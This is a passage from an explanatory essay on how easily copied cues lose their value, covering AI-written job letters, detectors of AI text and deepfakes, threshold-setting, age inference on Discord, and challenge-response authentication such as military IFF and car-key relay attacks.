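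Workers used the tool for only 17% of all letters in those months, but it weakened the cue for everyone. The cue's link to callbacks fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so a worker who spent ten minutes on a letter got less credit for it than before. Workers may have written some of the other letters with ChatGPT, since GPT-4 had come out a month earlier and the researchers couldn't observe its use.

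When choosing whom to call back, employers gave 22% more weight than before to a worker's reputation on the site, a cue that was harder to copy. This protects employers but makes it harder for newcomers, who have no reputation, to get their first job.

Cui and colleagues found no change in how many jobs employers filled, how many workers completed, or what the jobs paid. The simulated totals also changed very little, with the share of jobs filled falling by 1.5% and the combined gains of workers and employers by 1%. The large change in the simulation was in who got the work. A site can therefore lose an important cue with little change in its main business figures.

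### When a new tool makes a cue better

Easy imitation doesn't always make a cue less informative. It can even help the receiver if the people he is looking for are better at changing the cue, as in the simulation by Björkegren and colleagues. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) applies similar reasoning to pitches written with AI. In its model, the receiver could also learn more if AI helped weak candidates so much that their pitches became better than the experts', because he could then treat a brilliant pitch as a bad sign.

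The researchers had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT, then asked employers and investors to judge the writers' expertise. Access to ChatGPT raised the judges' errors by 4–9% overall but reduced them for writers from non-English-speaking countries. Experts in this group gained much more from the tool than non-experts did, possibly because poor English had been hiding what they knew.

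A simpler tool had similar benefits in a field experiment from before ChatGPT. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) gave some jobseekers software that corrected their writing, and employers hired them more often than jobseekers without it. They argued that clearer writing makes it easier for employers to decide to hire someone, but predicted that such help would probably "ruin" writing as a signal. A test of a cue should therefore measure how a new tool affects honest senders as well as mimics, and report the results separately for groups who may use the tool differently.

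### Whether readers notice

Employers on Freelancer.com could discount tailored letters as a class without knowing which ones a machine had written. Identifying individual machine-written letters seems to be much harder. In *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 Dutch university students write cover letters to four large companies, some with ChatGPT and some without. ChatGPT improved the weaker applicants' letters most. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read letters and did no better than chance at telling which writers had used ChatGPT. Recruiters who knew which writers had used it gave more credit to excellent letters written without it.

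Most readers may not wonder whether AI wrote a message. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex and to rate Alex on traits such as sincerity and intelligence. ChatGPT wrote all the emails, but the researchers told different groups different things about who had written them.

| What readers learned about the email | Average impression of Alex (standardised) |
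|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without AI | 0.39 |
| It might be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote all of it | −0.94 |

Readers who were told nothing about how the email was written judged Alex just as kindly as those who believed he had written every word. Even readers reminded that AI might have written it judged him as if the chance were only 19%. Yet 46% of participants said they had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks.

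These readers were less wary than real employers, perhaps because the email was imaginary and nobody lost money by misjudging Alex. Recent hiring experience also seems to matter. In the Freelancer.com data from Cui and colleagues, the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% for employers who had hired someone in the months before the tool arrived, and by 29% for the others.

Knowledge of the subject may not help, though. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) asked people to tell AI-written health advice from advice written by a person. They found little evidence that anyone could, and neither training nor having the illness in question made a difference. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) got a more hopeful result in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*.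 They recruited five people who used language models heavily for writing, and the group's majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles. A receiver could hire such readers, but the ordinary person who opens an email lacks their experience.

### The padlock and the badge

The padlock that web browsers used to show beside an address is an older example of a cue that became cheap. It meant that the connection was encrypted, but in a survey by the security company PhishLabs, more than 80% of respondents thought it showed that a site was legitimate or safe. The padlock was once somewhat useful as a cue because few scammers bothered to spend the money and effort needed to get a certificate. In December 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt began offering certificates to the public automatically and for free.

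PhishLabs found the padlock on about 25% of phishing sites in the third quarter of 2017. A year later the figure was 49%, and by the end of 2020 it was 84%. Even if every honest site had a padlock, the likelihood ratio would have been at most about 4 in 2017, 2 in 2018 and 1.2 in 2020. In 2023 Google replaced the padlock in its Chrome browser with a neutral icon.

Twitter's verified badge, a strong cue in Katyal's older data, lost its meaning much faster. On 9 November 2022 Twitter began selling it for $8 a month. The next day, a badged account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was now free, and Twitter soon suspended sales for a month. In October 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined 250 of the most popular posts on the site that spread false claims about the Israel–Hamas war. Badged accounts had posted 74% of them, which shows that the badge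 no longer protected readers. The figure is partly due to the site promoting paying users' posts, so it doesn't show that badge holders were more likely to lie.

People kept trusting both cues after the reason to trust them was gone. The padlock looked the same whether or not the site's owner had paid for a certificate, and a bought badge looked much like an earned one. Receivers are therefore unlikely to notice such a change by looking at the cue, and would need to know what it costs to get.

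### Detectors away from their benchmarks

Software can look for cues that people miss, but its published scores often come from the first row of the table at the start of this section. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested leading open-source detectors on a collection of fake and genuine videos, recordings and images that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' AUC (the ranking score that Katyal used, where 0.5 is chance) was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained human analysts. The fakes' makers may not have been trying to fool any detector, since newer tools and ordinary social media compression would be enough to change the cues.

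Chris Hays and colleagues (2023) found that simple rules built from a few yes-or-no questions detected bots in popular Twitter datasets nearly as well as the most advanced models. This was because of how researchers had gathered the accounts, and models trained on one dataset often failed on another. Katyal's experiment with rewritten tweets suggests that accuracy is likely to fall further when bot operators adapt to detection.

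Detectors of AI-written text are the main exception. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on many kinds of text. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors, even on texts run through software designed to disguise AI writing. This result covers only the disguises available in 2025.

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would not make the cover letter a useful cue again. It would show employers who had used AI, but not who can do the job, since able people use AI too. Likewise, if half of all honest customers let a language model write their emails, a fraud check that flags AI text will mostly flag honest customers, even if it never mistakes human writing for AI writing.

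The classifier in *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (Siraj, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, September 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell from a good score whether a system would survive imitation. It is meant to identify job adverts that lure people into forced labour. Anti-slavery charities supplied 164 adverts that had led to confirmed cases, and the researchers compared them with 300 from employers whom the charities' experts had vetted. On 93 adverts kept back for testing, the best version had an AUC of 0.99. Someone reading the adverts in the order it ranked them would have found 90% of the deceptive ones after 32 adverts, compared with 79 if they were ranked by a simple count of suspicious words.

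The confirmed outcomes are a strength, because most studies of this kind rely on someone's opinion of which adverts look bad. But the researchers never tested the classifier against advertisers trying to beat it. The deceptive adverts date from April 2022 to April 2024, and the researchers chose the test adverts at random from the whole collection rather than holding back the latest ones. They acknowledge that advertisers may adapt and that results from these years may not hold later.

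Some of the classifier's cues would probably survive longer than others. The most important cue was a readability score based on word and sentence length, with deceptive adverts using shorter, simpler words. Siraj and colleagues regard vocabulary as hard to fake, though they concede that a language model could improve it. The Dutch experiment suggests this would be easy, because ChatGPT lengthened the words in students' cover letters without being asked to and cut grammatical mistakes by 39%. An advertiser who used it only to save time would therefore weaken the classifier's most important cue by accident.

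References to visas or sponsorship appeared in 49% of the deceptive adverts and 4% of the legitimate ones, a ratio of about 13. An advertiser who needs to attract migrants can't easily leave them out, but an honest employer who recruits abroad has to mention visas too. The researchers say the legitimate adverts were mostly for domestic jobs, so some of the ratio may reflect the difference between foreign and domestic recruitment. Paying people to rewrite the deceptive adverts would test how easily this cue can be dropped, and adding honest adverts for jobs abroad would test how much of the ratio comes from that difference.

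### A test with paid mimics

A designer can start with existing data, training the classifier on cases from before a certain date and testing it on later ones. Repeating this for several dates and comparing the results with those from a random split shows how quickly the cues have been losing value. On Freelancer.com, a random split of cover letters from before ChatGPT would have made tailoring look like a reliable cue, but a test on letters from 2024 would have shown that it no longer was.

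Splitting the data by date catches only imitation that has already happened, so even the latest cases will look reassuring if nobody has used the cue to make decisions yet. The designer therefore has to create an incentive to imitate, by recruiting people who lack the hidden property and paying them only if the classifier accepts them. Otherwise, they will stop at the first attempt that looks good enough. They should be allowed any tool a real mimic could use, including language models, and should work on a separate copy of the system so that nobody outside the test gets hurt. Honest people should be tested on the same copy, because a classifier may stop every mimic by rejecting nearly everybody.

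In the Kenya experiment, disclosing the formulas showed that what participants know makes a large difference. The designer could tell one group only what acceptance is worth. A second group could also see examples of people the classifier accepted, which a real mimic can often find. A third could get the full list of cues and their weights, as if the rule had leaked. The designer should record what each participant spends, including time valued at a reasonable wage.

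The next table gives invented results for a classifier that screens new sellers on a shopping site. Each figure is the pass rate, the share of mimics the classifier accepts.

| Spending per attempt | Know only the reward | Also see accepted sellers | Also know the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $1 | 8% | 20% | 30% |
| $5 | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| $20 | 30% | 55% | 85% |

An ordinary test would report the 5% in the top row. For a more realistic figure, the designer needs to estimate what acceptance is worth to a mimic. Her average profit is the pass rate times that value, minus what she spends. If acceptance is worth $20, a mimic who knows only the reward does best by spending nothing, and 5% is about right. One who has seen accepted sellers does best by spending $1, and passes 20% of the time. One who knows the rule does best by spending $5, and passes 60% of the time. If acceptance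 is worth $100, the mimic who knows the rule does best by spending $20, and passes 85% of the time.

A classifier therefore has no single accuracy. Its designer should publish the whole table, or a curve of mimics' pass rate against their spending for each level of knowledge, along with the share of honest people accepted. Someone who wants to use the classifier for another purpose can then look up the figure that fits the new stakes. Most claims that a system is "95% accurate" omit what the mimics knew and what they stood to gain.

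The test should also allow repeated attempts if the real system does, since a mimic who passes 20% of the time has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. It also needs enough mimics to estimate the pass rate precisely. If 30 of 100 paid mimics pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%. If none of 100 passes, the true rate could still be about 3%, which is a lot of fraud on a site with a million applicants.

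People paid a few dollars for an afternoon of mimicry will be less inventive than someone who makes a living from fraud, so the results are better read as the minimum a determined mimic could achieve. The test also can't measure the effect of tools that don't exist yet. For example, freelancers paid to take part in 2021 would not have discovered that tailored letters would soon cost almost nothing to produce.

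The designer therefore needs to watch for drift after the launch. The simplest sign is a change in how common a cue is, which the designer can measure without knowing who is honest. On Freelancer.com, the average tailoring score jumped in the month the site introduced its tool. The change can be small if dishonest people are rare. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the share who show the cue rises only from 81.5% to 84.4% when 30% of the remaining dishonest applicants copy it. Checking 200 accepted people at random would show the difference much more clearly. If the checks caught every dishonest person, they would find about one before the copying started and about eight afterwards.

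Watching pairs of cues that normally go together also helps. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent more time on their letters wrote more tailored ones. In letters written with the site's tool, this relationship reversed. An employer could not have seen that, but the site recorded both the letters and the time spent on them, so it could have noticed the reversal before any of the new hires had finished a job.

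## Setting the threshold when honest people lack the right cues

A receiver that notices more mimics getting in still has to decide whether the cue is good enough to act on. That depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose that the receiver gains *b* by accepting an honest person (*b* no longer stands for the base rate), loses *l* by accepting a mimic, and gains or loses nothing by refusing someone. If the chance that a person is dishonest is *q*, accepting that person is worth

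(1 − *q*)*b* − *ql*

on average, which is positive as long as

*q* < *b* / (*b* + *l*).

If an honest customer is worth 1 and a mimic costs 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

In the earlier example with 900 honest and 100 dishonest applicants, 810 honest people and 5 dishonest ones showed the cue before anyone copied it. At these stakes, the gains from accepting 810 honest people equal the losses from accepting 40.5 dishonest ones, so the cue stops being worth accepting once about 37% of the other 95 dishonest applicants copy it. Beyond that point, a receiver that can't investigate further does best to refuse everyone who shows the cue, including the 810 honest people, whose behavior hasn't changed. It was already refusing the 90 honest people who lacked the cue.

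| Loss from a mimic, if an honest person is worth 1 | Highest acceptable chance of dishonesty | Share of the other 95 who can copy the cue before it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | All of them |
| 20 | 4.8% | 37% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 12% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.5% | None, because the cue was never good enough |

The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A shop that turns away an honest customer loses a sale, but the customer may lose something she needs. If each honest person who is refused loses 2, in addition to the receiver's loss of 1, *b* becomes 3 and the threshold rises to 13%. The cue would then be worth accepting even if every dishonest applicant copied it, since they would make up only 11% of the people who show it. A receiver that ignores the harm to the people it refuses will be stricter than it should be.

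### Passengers who had to prove themselves

If an attack would harm a taxi driver 10,000 times as much as a fare would benefit him, he should refuse anyone whose chance of attacking him is above about one in 10,000. He could then drive past every member of a group in which 9,998 out of 10,000 people only want a ride.

In New York, this caution hurt young Black passengers. Gambetta told Social Science Bites that proving they were real passengers was "too costly" and "too complicated" for them. The Black author Lawrence Otis Graham tried anyway, buying copies of the *Wall Street Journal* and waving them to make drivers stop. In London, Black footballers had to send a white friend to hail a cab for them at night.

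A robber can buy a newspaper too, so carrying one doesn't prove much. It may still persuade a driver to stop and ask a few questions, which an honest passenger can answer more easily than a robber can. A passenger might also carry his leather jacket over his arm to show that it hides no weapon. An older white woman doesn't have to do any of this, because drivers already trust the cues she gives without trying.

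### When changing a cue costs some people more

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a receiver that must apply one rule to two groups, one of which finds it harder to change its features. Their motivating cases include American college admissions, where richer families can pay for coaching that raises a test score without making the student any better prepared.

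Suppose students who would score at least 60 without coaching are qualified, and a place is worth $1,000 to every student. Coaching costs group A students $100 a point, so they will buy up to 10 points. Group B students have to travel further and give up paid work, so each point costs them $250 and they will buy up to 4.

| Score the college requires | Lowest uncoached score that gets in, group A | Lowest uncoached score that gets in, group B | Mistakes |
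|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54 | 60 | Admits unqualified students from A |
| 67 | 57 | 63 | Admits unqualified students from A and refuses qualified students from B |
| 70 | 60 | 66 | Refuses qualified students from B |

A bar below 64 would admit unqualified students from both groups, and one above 70 would reject qualified students from both. Any sensible bar lies in between, where every mistake either favours group A or harms group B. Hu and colleagues prove this pattern holds generally in their model, even when the college knows exactly what each group pays.

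Subsidizing group B's costs can leave both groups worse off. In one of the paper's examples, the receiver pays about 44% of group B's costs and then raises its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before the subsidy, it classified everyone in group B correctly. Afterwards, it refuses some qualified members, and the others pay more than before to be accepted. By the paper's formulas, someone in group B with a natural score of 0.38 used to spend 17% of what acceptance was worth, and now spends 82% even with the subsidy. Group A is also worse off, and only the receiver gains. The researchers point out that a receiver can avoid this by offering the subsidy without raising its threshold.

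### How strict to be

Even people whom a strict rule accepts may pay for it. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the *social burden* of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to pay to get it:

*B*₊(*f*) = E[min *c*(*x*, *x*′) | *y* = 1],

where *c*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of moving from a person's real features *x* to features *x*′ that the rule *f* accepts, and *y* = 1 means that the person deserves acceptance.

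An example from *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) illustrates the trade-off. Scores run from 1 to 100, and people with a score of at least 50 are qualified. Acceptance has a payoff of 1, and each point a person adds to their score reduces their payoff by 1/3. The table assumes one person at each score.

| Bar | Unqualified people who get in | Total cost to qualified people |
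|---|---|---|
| 50 | Those with 48 and 49 | 0 |
| 51 | The one with 49 | 1/3 |
| 52 | Nobody | 1 |

A bar of 52 is perfectly accurate, but it burdens the qualified people with 50 and 51, who have to move up to reach it. Raising the bar to 51 keeps out one unqualified person and puts a burden of 1/3 on qualified people. Raising it to 52 keeps out one more unqualified person and adds another 2/3.

Milli and colleagues prove that a receiver can't avoid this trade-off under a broad class of assumptions about how hard it is to change one's cues. Any rule that is more accurate than one that ignores gaming also places a greater burden on honest people. They also show that the burden can grow faster for a disadvantaged group. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If a lender raises its minimum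 score from 58 to 60, a reliable borrower with a score of 60 has to do nothing, while an equally reliable one with 50 needs ten more points instead of eight. The difference in scores comes from data, but the researchers had to assume how hard each extra point is to gain.

The best bar depends on how much harm unqualified people do when they get in. In the example, if each one does harm worth 20, a bar of 52 is clearly best. If the harm is only 0.5, the first increase is worth making and the second isn't. Milli and colleagues discuss disaster aid. The people who need help most may be least able to change how they look to a classifier, which is a reason for leniency. But supplies are limited, and people who game the system use up aid that others need. The researchers therefore recommend a bar between the one that ignores gaming and the one that best prevents it.

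They also suggest raising the threshold gradually, because people take time to learn to game a new rule. Self-published romance authors, for instance, swapped advice in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's recommendations. A lender or platform that starts with the strictest rule burdens honest people to prevent gaming that hardly anyone has learned to do.

Another option is to give the receiver less precise information. Braverman and Garg find cases in which adding noise to people's scores makes a rule more accurate and also equalises its error rates across two groups. Without noise, the smaller group in their example does worse whether its members find it harder or easier than the majority to change their scores, because the receiver sets the threshold to suit the majority. Limiting what the receiver sees is also easier to enforce than a promise to decide at random, because once nobody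 is gaming the scores, the receiver would get better results by breaking that promise and using a sharp cutoff.

### False accusations of using AI

A cue can also mislead because it has an innocent explanation in one group. Milli and colleagues imagine an employer who takes grammatical mistakes as a sign that an applicant is careless. A careful applicant writing in her second language may also make mistakes, and the employer will then underrate her.

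Early detectors of AI-written text penalised such writers for a different reason. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays but few of the American ones. Many detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a small vocabulary tend to choose common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the rate fell to about 12%. An honest student could therefore avoid a false accusation most easily by having AI rewrite her essay, even though the detectors were meant to catch AI use.

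Those detectors are now out of date, and the best current ones make far fewer mistakes. In the 2025 tests by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram could keep false accusations to 0.5% or less and still catch AI-written text reliably. But when Kevin Stowe and colleagues tested 16 detection systems on student essays that year, essays by English learners were still more likely to trigger a false alarm. The biases varied between systems, so a result for one detector is weak evidence about another.

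A detector can have a low overall error rate but a high one for a small group. If one writer in fifty is a non-native speaker, a detector that falsely accuses 20% of them and nobody else has an overall error rate of only 0.4%. A school that buys a detector should therefore ask for its error rate on writers like its own students.

The threshold rule also shows how low that rate has to be. Suppose a school thinks that accusing an honest student does 20 times as much harm as missing a dishonest one. Then *b* is 20 and *l* is 1, so the school should accept an essay as honest unless the chance that AI wrote it is above 20/21, or about 95%. Suppose also that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays and the detector catches 90 of those 100.

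| Honest essays the detector flags | Honest writers accused | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 5% |
| 5% | 45 | 33% |
| 61% | 549 | 86% |

A rate of 0.5% only just meets the school's standard. If fewer students cheat, even that is too high.

Clearing one's name can also be a burden. Australia's ABC News reported in 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, most of them involving AI. The university called the figures overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigating. Some students had to hand over handwritten notes and their internet search history. The university stopped using its AI detector in March 2025.

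### Guessing someone's age

Online services face the same problem when they try to keep children away from adult material. Many now use *age inference*, guessing a person's age from their behaviour or face instead of asking everyone for a document. KGI's *Age Assurance Online Technical Assessment Report* (2026) judges such systems by their accuracy, privacy, resistance to circumvention and "availability", meaning whether people who are old enough can get in.

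A service that restricts users when in doubt becomes less available to honest people. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, the company defaults to a more restricted experience when it isn't confident about someone's age. This is reasonable if exposing a child to harmful material is much worse than annoying an adult. But if a service requires 95% confidence that a user is an adult, and each of 100 accounts has a 90% chance of belonging to one, it will restrict all 100, about 90 of which will belong to adults.

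The chat platform Discord introduced age inference more widely in September 2026, after postponing it in February because users objected. Its model uses how long an account has existed, what kinds of servers (group chats) it belongs to, whether it has a payment method on file, and general activity patterns. Discord says that the model doesn't use message content and assigns an age group only when its confidence is high. Otherwise, Discord says, the account is "unconfirmed", and users must confirm that they are adults to see some adult content or change certain settings. New accounts start as unconfirmed.

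Some honest adults can show these cues more easily than others. A forty-year-old who joined yesterday has no account history, and a teenager can use an older brother's account or buy an old account.

Discord emphasised that more than 90% of users would not have to confirm their age. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because most users never try to open restricted content, so they have no reason to confirm their age. In February, AppleInsider's *Discord caves under pressure, won't verify user ages yet* noted that the company had not said how accurate the system was. Discord claimed in its September announcement that the system was as accurate as biometric methods, and concedes on its help page that "a small percent of accounts will land in the wrong group". If that percentage were 1%, the system would misclassify 100,000 of every 10 million accounts.

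An adult placed in the wrong group can appeal in several ways, depending on region and device. The first two columns of the next table summarize Discord's description of the main methods. The other two list who might have trouble with each method and how a teenager might get past it.

| Way to appeal | What happens to the data | Honest adults it may exclude | How a teenager might pass |
|---|---|---|---|
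| Credit card | A payment company keeps limited records | People without a card | Borrow a parent's card |
| Age range from Apple or Google | The app store shares an age group, not a birthdate | People without a suitable phone or account | Use a phone set up for an adult |
| Video selfie | The user's own device analyses it | People who look young | Ask an older friend to sit in front of the camera |
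| Identity document and selfie | The checking company deletes both afterwards | People without a document, or afraid to upload one | Find an adult willing to do the whole check |

People have good reason to fear uploading documents. CyberInsider's *Discord delays age verification rollout after community backlash* describes a breach, disclosed in October 2025, that exposed about 70,000 images of government identity documents. Users had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age that they thought were wrong. Discord has since dropped the company involved and requires facial age estimation to run on the user's own device.

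That reduces the risk but doesn't satisfy everyone. EFF, an American digital-rights group, calls laws that require age checks "a censorship and surveillance nightmare". GamesRadar+'s *After co-founder apology, Discord rolls out "rightfully" controversial age verification system anyway* reports that users first became alarmed at the prospect of giving documents to outside companies.

Asking every adult to confirm their age isn't obviously kinder than inferring it. In the UK, Discord doesn't use its model to assign ages, so every adult who wants restricted content has to confirm their age. With inference, most adults can skip this step, and only those the model can't recognise as adults have to complete it.

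### What a fair appeal needs

An appeal gives an honest person a second chance to show a cue that a mimic would find harder to produce. Producing it must not take more money, time or privacy than the honest person can spare. Waving a newspaper at a taxi is easy for an honest passenger, but it is no harder for a mimic. A ten-minute conversation about her essay may work better for a student accused of using AI, because she already knows why she wrote it as she did, while someone who had a machine write it would first have to study it. A student who is nervous, or who speaks English less well than she writes it, should be able to show her notes and drafts instead.

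The appeal doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that 80% of the other 95 dishonest applicants have copied the cue, so the receiver has refused 891 people who showed it, 810 honest and 81 dishonest. All of them appeal, and 95% of the honest people pass. If accepting an honest person gains 1 and accepting a dishonest one loses 20, the receiver benefits from accepting those who pass as long as fewer than about 47% of the dishonest people pass.

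Repeated attempts can quickly use up this margin, so it helps that Discord may limit how often someone can retry a method. But an adult who looks sixteen will probably look sixteen in every selfie, so he needs a different kind of appeal more than another attempt.

Passing a burdensome appeal is also weaker evidence of honesty. If half of the honest people in the example give up because they don't want to upload a passport, while every mimic still appeals, the receiver can tolerate a pass rate among mimics of only about 24%, instead of 47%. A service that makes its appeal unpleasant to discourage mimics may drive away mainly honest people.

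## Adding proof that is hard to copy

An appeal helps only if honest people can produce something that mimics can't. The receiver has to ask for another kind of evidence when mimics can copy every cue it normally reads. It can test what people know, demand a reply that requires a secret key, rely on a third party's word, or make people put something of their own at risk.

### Questions that only insiders can answer

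A Belfast taxi driver who was unsure about a passenger could question him. Most drivers had grown up in the city and knew which pubs, clubs and streets were Catholic or Protestant, so a passenger's destination alone could suggest his religion. Passengers judged drivers in the same way. One driver avoided asking for directions because passengers would assume he belonged to the other religion if he didn't know the area, and might then attack his car.

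Such questions take a genuine passenger almost no effort because he already knows the answers. A mimic has to learn them without knowing which he will need. Suppose a local knows 95% of the things a driver might ask about, a gunman who spent an evening preparing knows 25%, and the driver asks three questions at random.

| Driver's rule | Locals who pass | Prepared gunmen who pass | Gunmen who pass if they can look up 95% of the answers |
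|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers right | 86% | 1.6% | 86% |
| At least two right | 99% | 16% | 99% |

The strict rule, which allows no mistakes, gives a likelihood ratio of about 55 but turns away one local in seven. Allowing one mistake lets nearly all locals pass, but also about one gunman in six.

The last column shows why knowledge tests weaken when AI can supply the answers. A taxi driver would notice a passenger consulting his phone before every reply, but in a text chat the receiver sees only the reply, so a mimic can paste each question into a language model unnoticed.

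*The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods* (2015) turns this kind of questioning into a method for sociologists. It draws on the parlour game that inspired Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence, in which a judge puts written questions to a hidden man and a hidden woman. The woman answers naturally, the man pretends to be a woman, and the judge has to find questions that reveal which is which. Turing replaced one of the players with a computer. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in 2025 with five-minute text chats. Judges picked GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular kind of person, as the human 73% of the time, so a few minutes of typed questions can't establish even that the other party is human.

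Questions about private events are harder for an impostor to answer. An impostor can't use a language model to find out what two colleagues said over lunch last Tuesday unless one of them wrote it down where the impostor could get it. But a private fact works like a password, and anyone who overhears the answer can repeat it.

### Challenge and response

In the Second World War, radar showed an approaching aircraft as a dot that could be a friend or an enemy, so air forces fitted their planes with transponders, radios that send an identifying reply when a radar signal reaches them. These systems became known as *identification friend or foe* (IFF). A German model replied with a code that ground crews set before each flight, so anyone who learned the day's code could copy it. It also replied to signals from any source, so the British built a device that triggered the German transponders, and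 their night fighters followed the replies to the aircraft.

The *Protocols* chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* recounts that in January 1944 the Allies learned from decoded messages that Germany was tracking their bombers by triggering the bombers' own transponders. The method worked at twice the normal range of radar.

A longer fixed code is harder to guess, but it can still be copied. Early remote car keys broadcast a serial number, and from about 1995 thieves could buy "grabbers" that recorded the number and replayed it once the owner had gone. Manufacturers doubled the length of the code from 16 to 32 bits and advertised "over 4 billion codes", but grabbers could still record and replay the longer codes.

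The solution is to ask a different question every time. The radar sends a random number *N*, the *challenge*. The aircraft, whose name is *B*, encrypts its name and the number with a secret key *K* and sends back the result, which cryptographers write as

{*B*, *N*}ₖ.

The radar also has the key, so it can check that the reply contains the number it has just sent. An enemy can record the exchange, but the next challenge will almost certainly be different. If the number has 32 bits, an enemy who has recorded 900,000 replies can answer only about one new challenge in 4,800. Some later NATO systems also encrypt the challenge, so that an aircraft doesn't reply to every challenger.

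A correct reply proves that something with access to the key has answered this particular challenge. It doesn't prove that the thing in front of the receiver has the key. Anderson gives several examples of how this difference, or a careless design, can defeat the system:

- An early South African electricity meter checked only that each payment code differed from the previous one. A customer could buy two cheap codes and enter them alternately forever.
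- Volkswagen used the same master keys for millions of cars, so a thief who extracted one could attack them all.
- An enemy bomber that receives a challenge from a fighter can send it on to another fighter in the same formation and return that fighter's correct reply as its own. Including the name *B* in the reply prevents this, because the name will be wrong.
- A thief can hold one radio relay near a house and another near the car outside. The car's challenge reaches the key on the hall table, the key answers, and the car unlocks.

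A relay attack on a car key works even if the encryption is perfect, because the real key produces the correct response. Car thefts in the UK rose by 56% in 2017, although about half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved plugging a device into the car rather than relaying the key's signal.

A South African officer told Anderson about a military version from the late 1980s. In his account, Cuban pilots flying from Angola relayed South African challenges to South African bombers, and used the bombers' replies to get through the air defences. Another former officer disputed this, saying South Africa's equipment didn't yet use encryption and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory.

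Measuring how long a car key takes to reply can prevent attackers from relaying its signal over long distances. Newer keys can use radio pulses to measure the distance between key and car to within 10 centimetres. This shows that the key is close by, but not that its owner is holding it.

### Silence is not proof of an enemy

An aircraft that doesn't reply may still be harmless. Its transponder may be broken or switched off, it may belong to an ally with different keys, or it may be a small civilian plane that never had one. Suppose 90 of 100 aircraft in an area are friendly, 8 are civilian planes without transponders, and 2 are hostile. If 2% of the friendly transponders fail, about 12 aircraft will stay silent, and only 2 will be enemies. Shooting at every silent aircraft would mean attacking about five harmless ones, most of them civilian, for every enemy.

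The fault can also lie with the receiver. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. According to The Washington Times (2025), the ship's IFF system had malfunctioned, and the crew members who had just come on shift didn't know. The returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown, although other data should have shown that they were friendly. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second jet, but that missile deactivated before impact.

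Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* reports that investigators found outdated IFF images, missing displays for the newest encrypted mode, and repeated failures of the data link that the ships and aircraft used to share positions. In a statement quoted by the defence publisher Janes, the Navy blamed poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group.

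A receiver should therefore regularly challenge a known friend. If the challenge fails to identify that friend, the receiver can't infer anything from a stranger's silence. The same caution would apply to any authenticated emblem for hospitals, since the lack of an emblem wouldn't make a building a target.

### Credentials from a third party

A secret key works only if the receiver and the honest sender have arranged it beforehand, which strangers haven't. Strangers can instead use a *credential*, a statement about someone that a third party issues and the receiver can verify, such as a passport or a professional licence. A digital credential carries a signature that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check. The holder can also have her own secret key, which she uses to answer a challenge and show that the credential is hers.

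A credential backed by proof that is hard to copy is very hard to forge, so mimics usually steal, buy or borrow a real one. Anderson describes how criminals get valid codes from bank customers who log in with a code-generating device. A fake website invites the customer to log in while the criminal opens a session with the real bank. The criminal passes the bank's challenge to the customer and her correct reply back to the bank. A robber with a knife can also use the device to check that his victim has told him the right PIN.

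Using one credential for many purposes is also dangerous. Anderson describes an attack in which a pornographic website asks a visitor to prove his age by signing a random-looking message with his phone. The message is actually an order for gold coins that the site's owners have placed in his name.

Honest people also lose credentials, and replacing them is a burden. When Anderson lost a key to his Mercedes, he had to pay more than £200, show his passport and the car's papers, and wait a week. A simpler procedure would also have made it easier for a thief to get a key.

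### Proving that someone is a person

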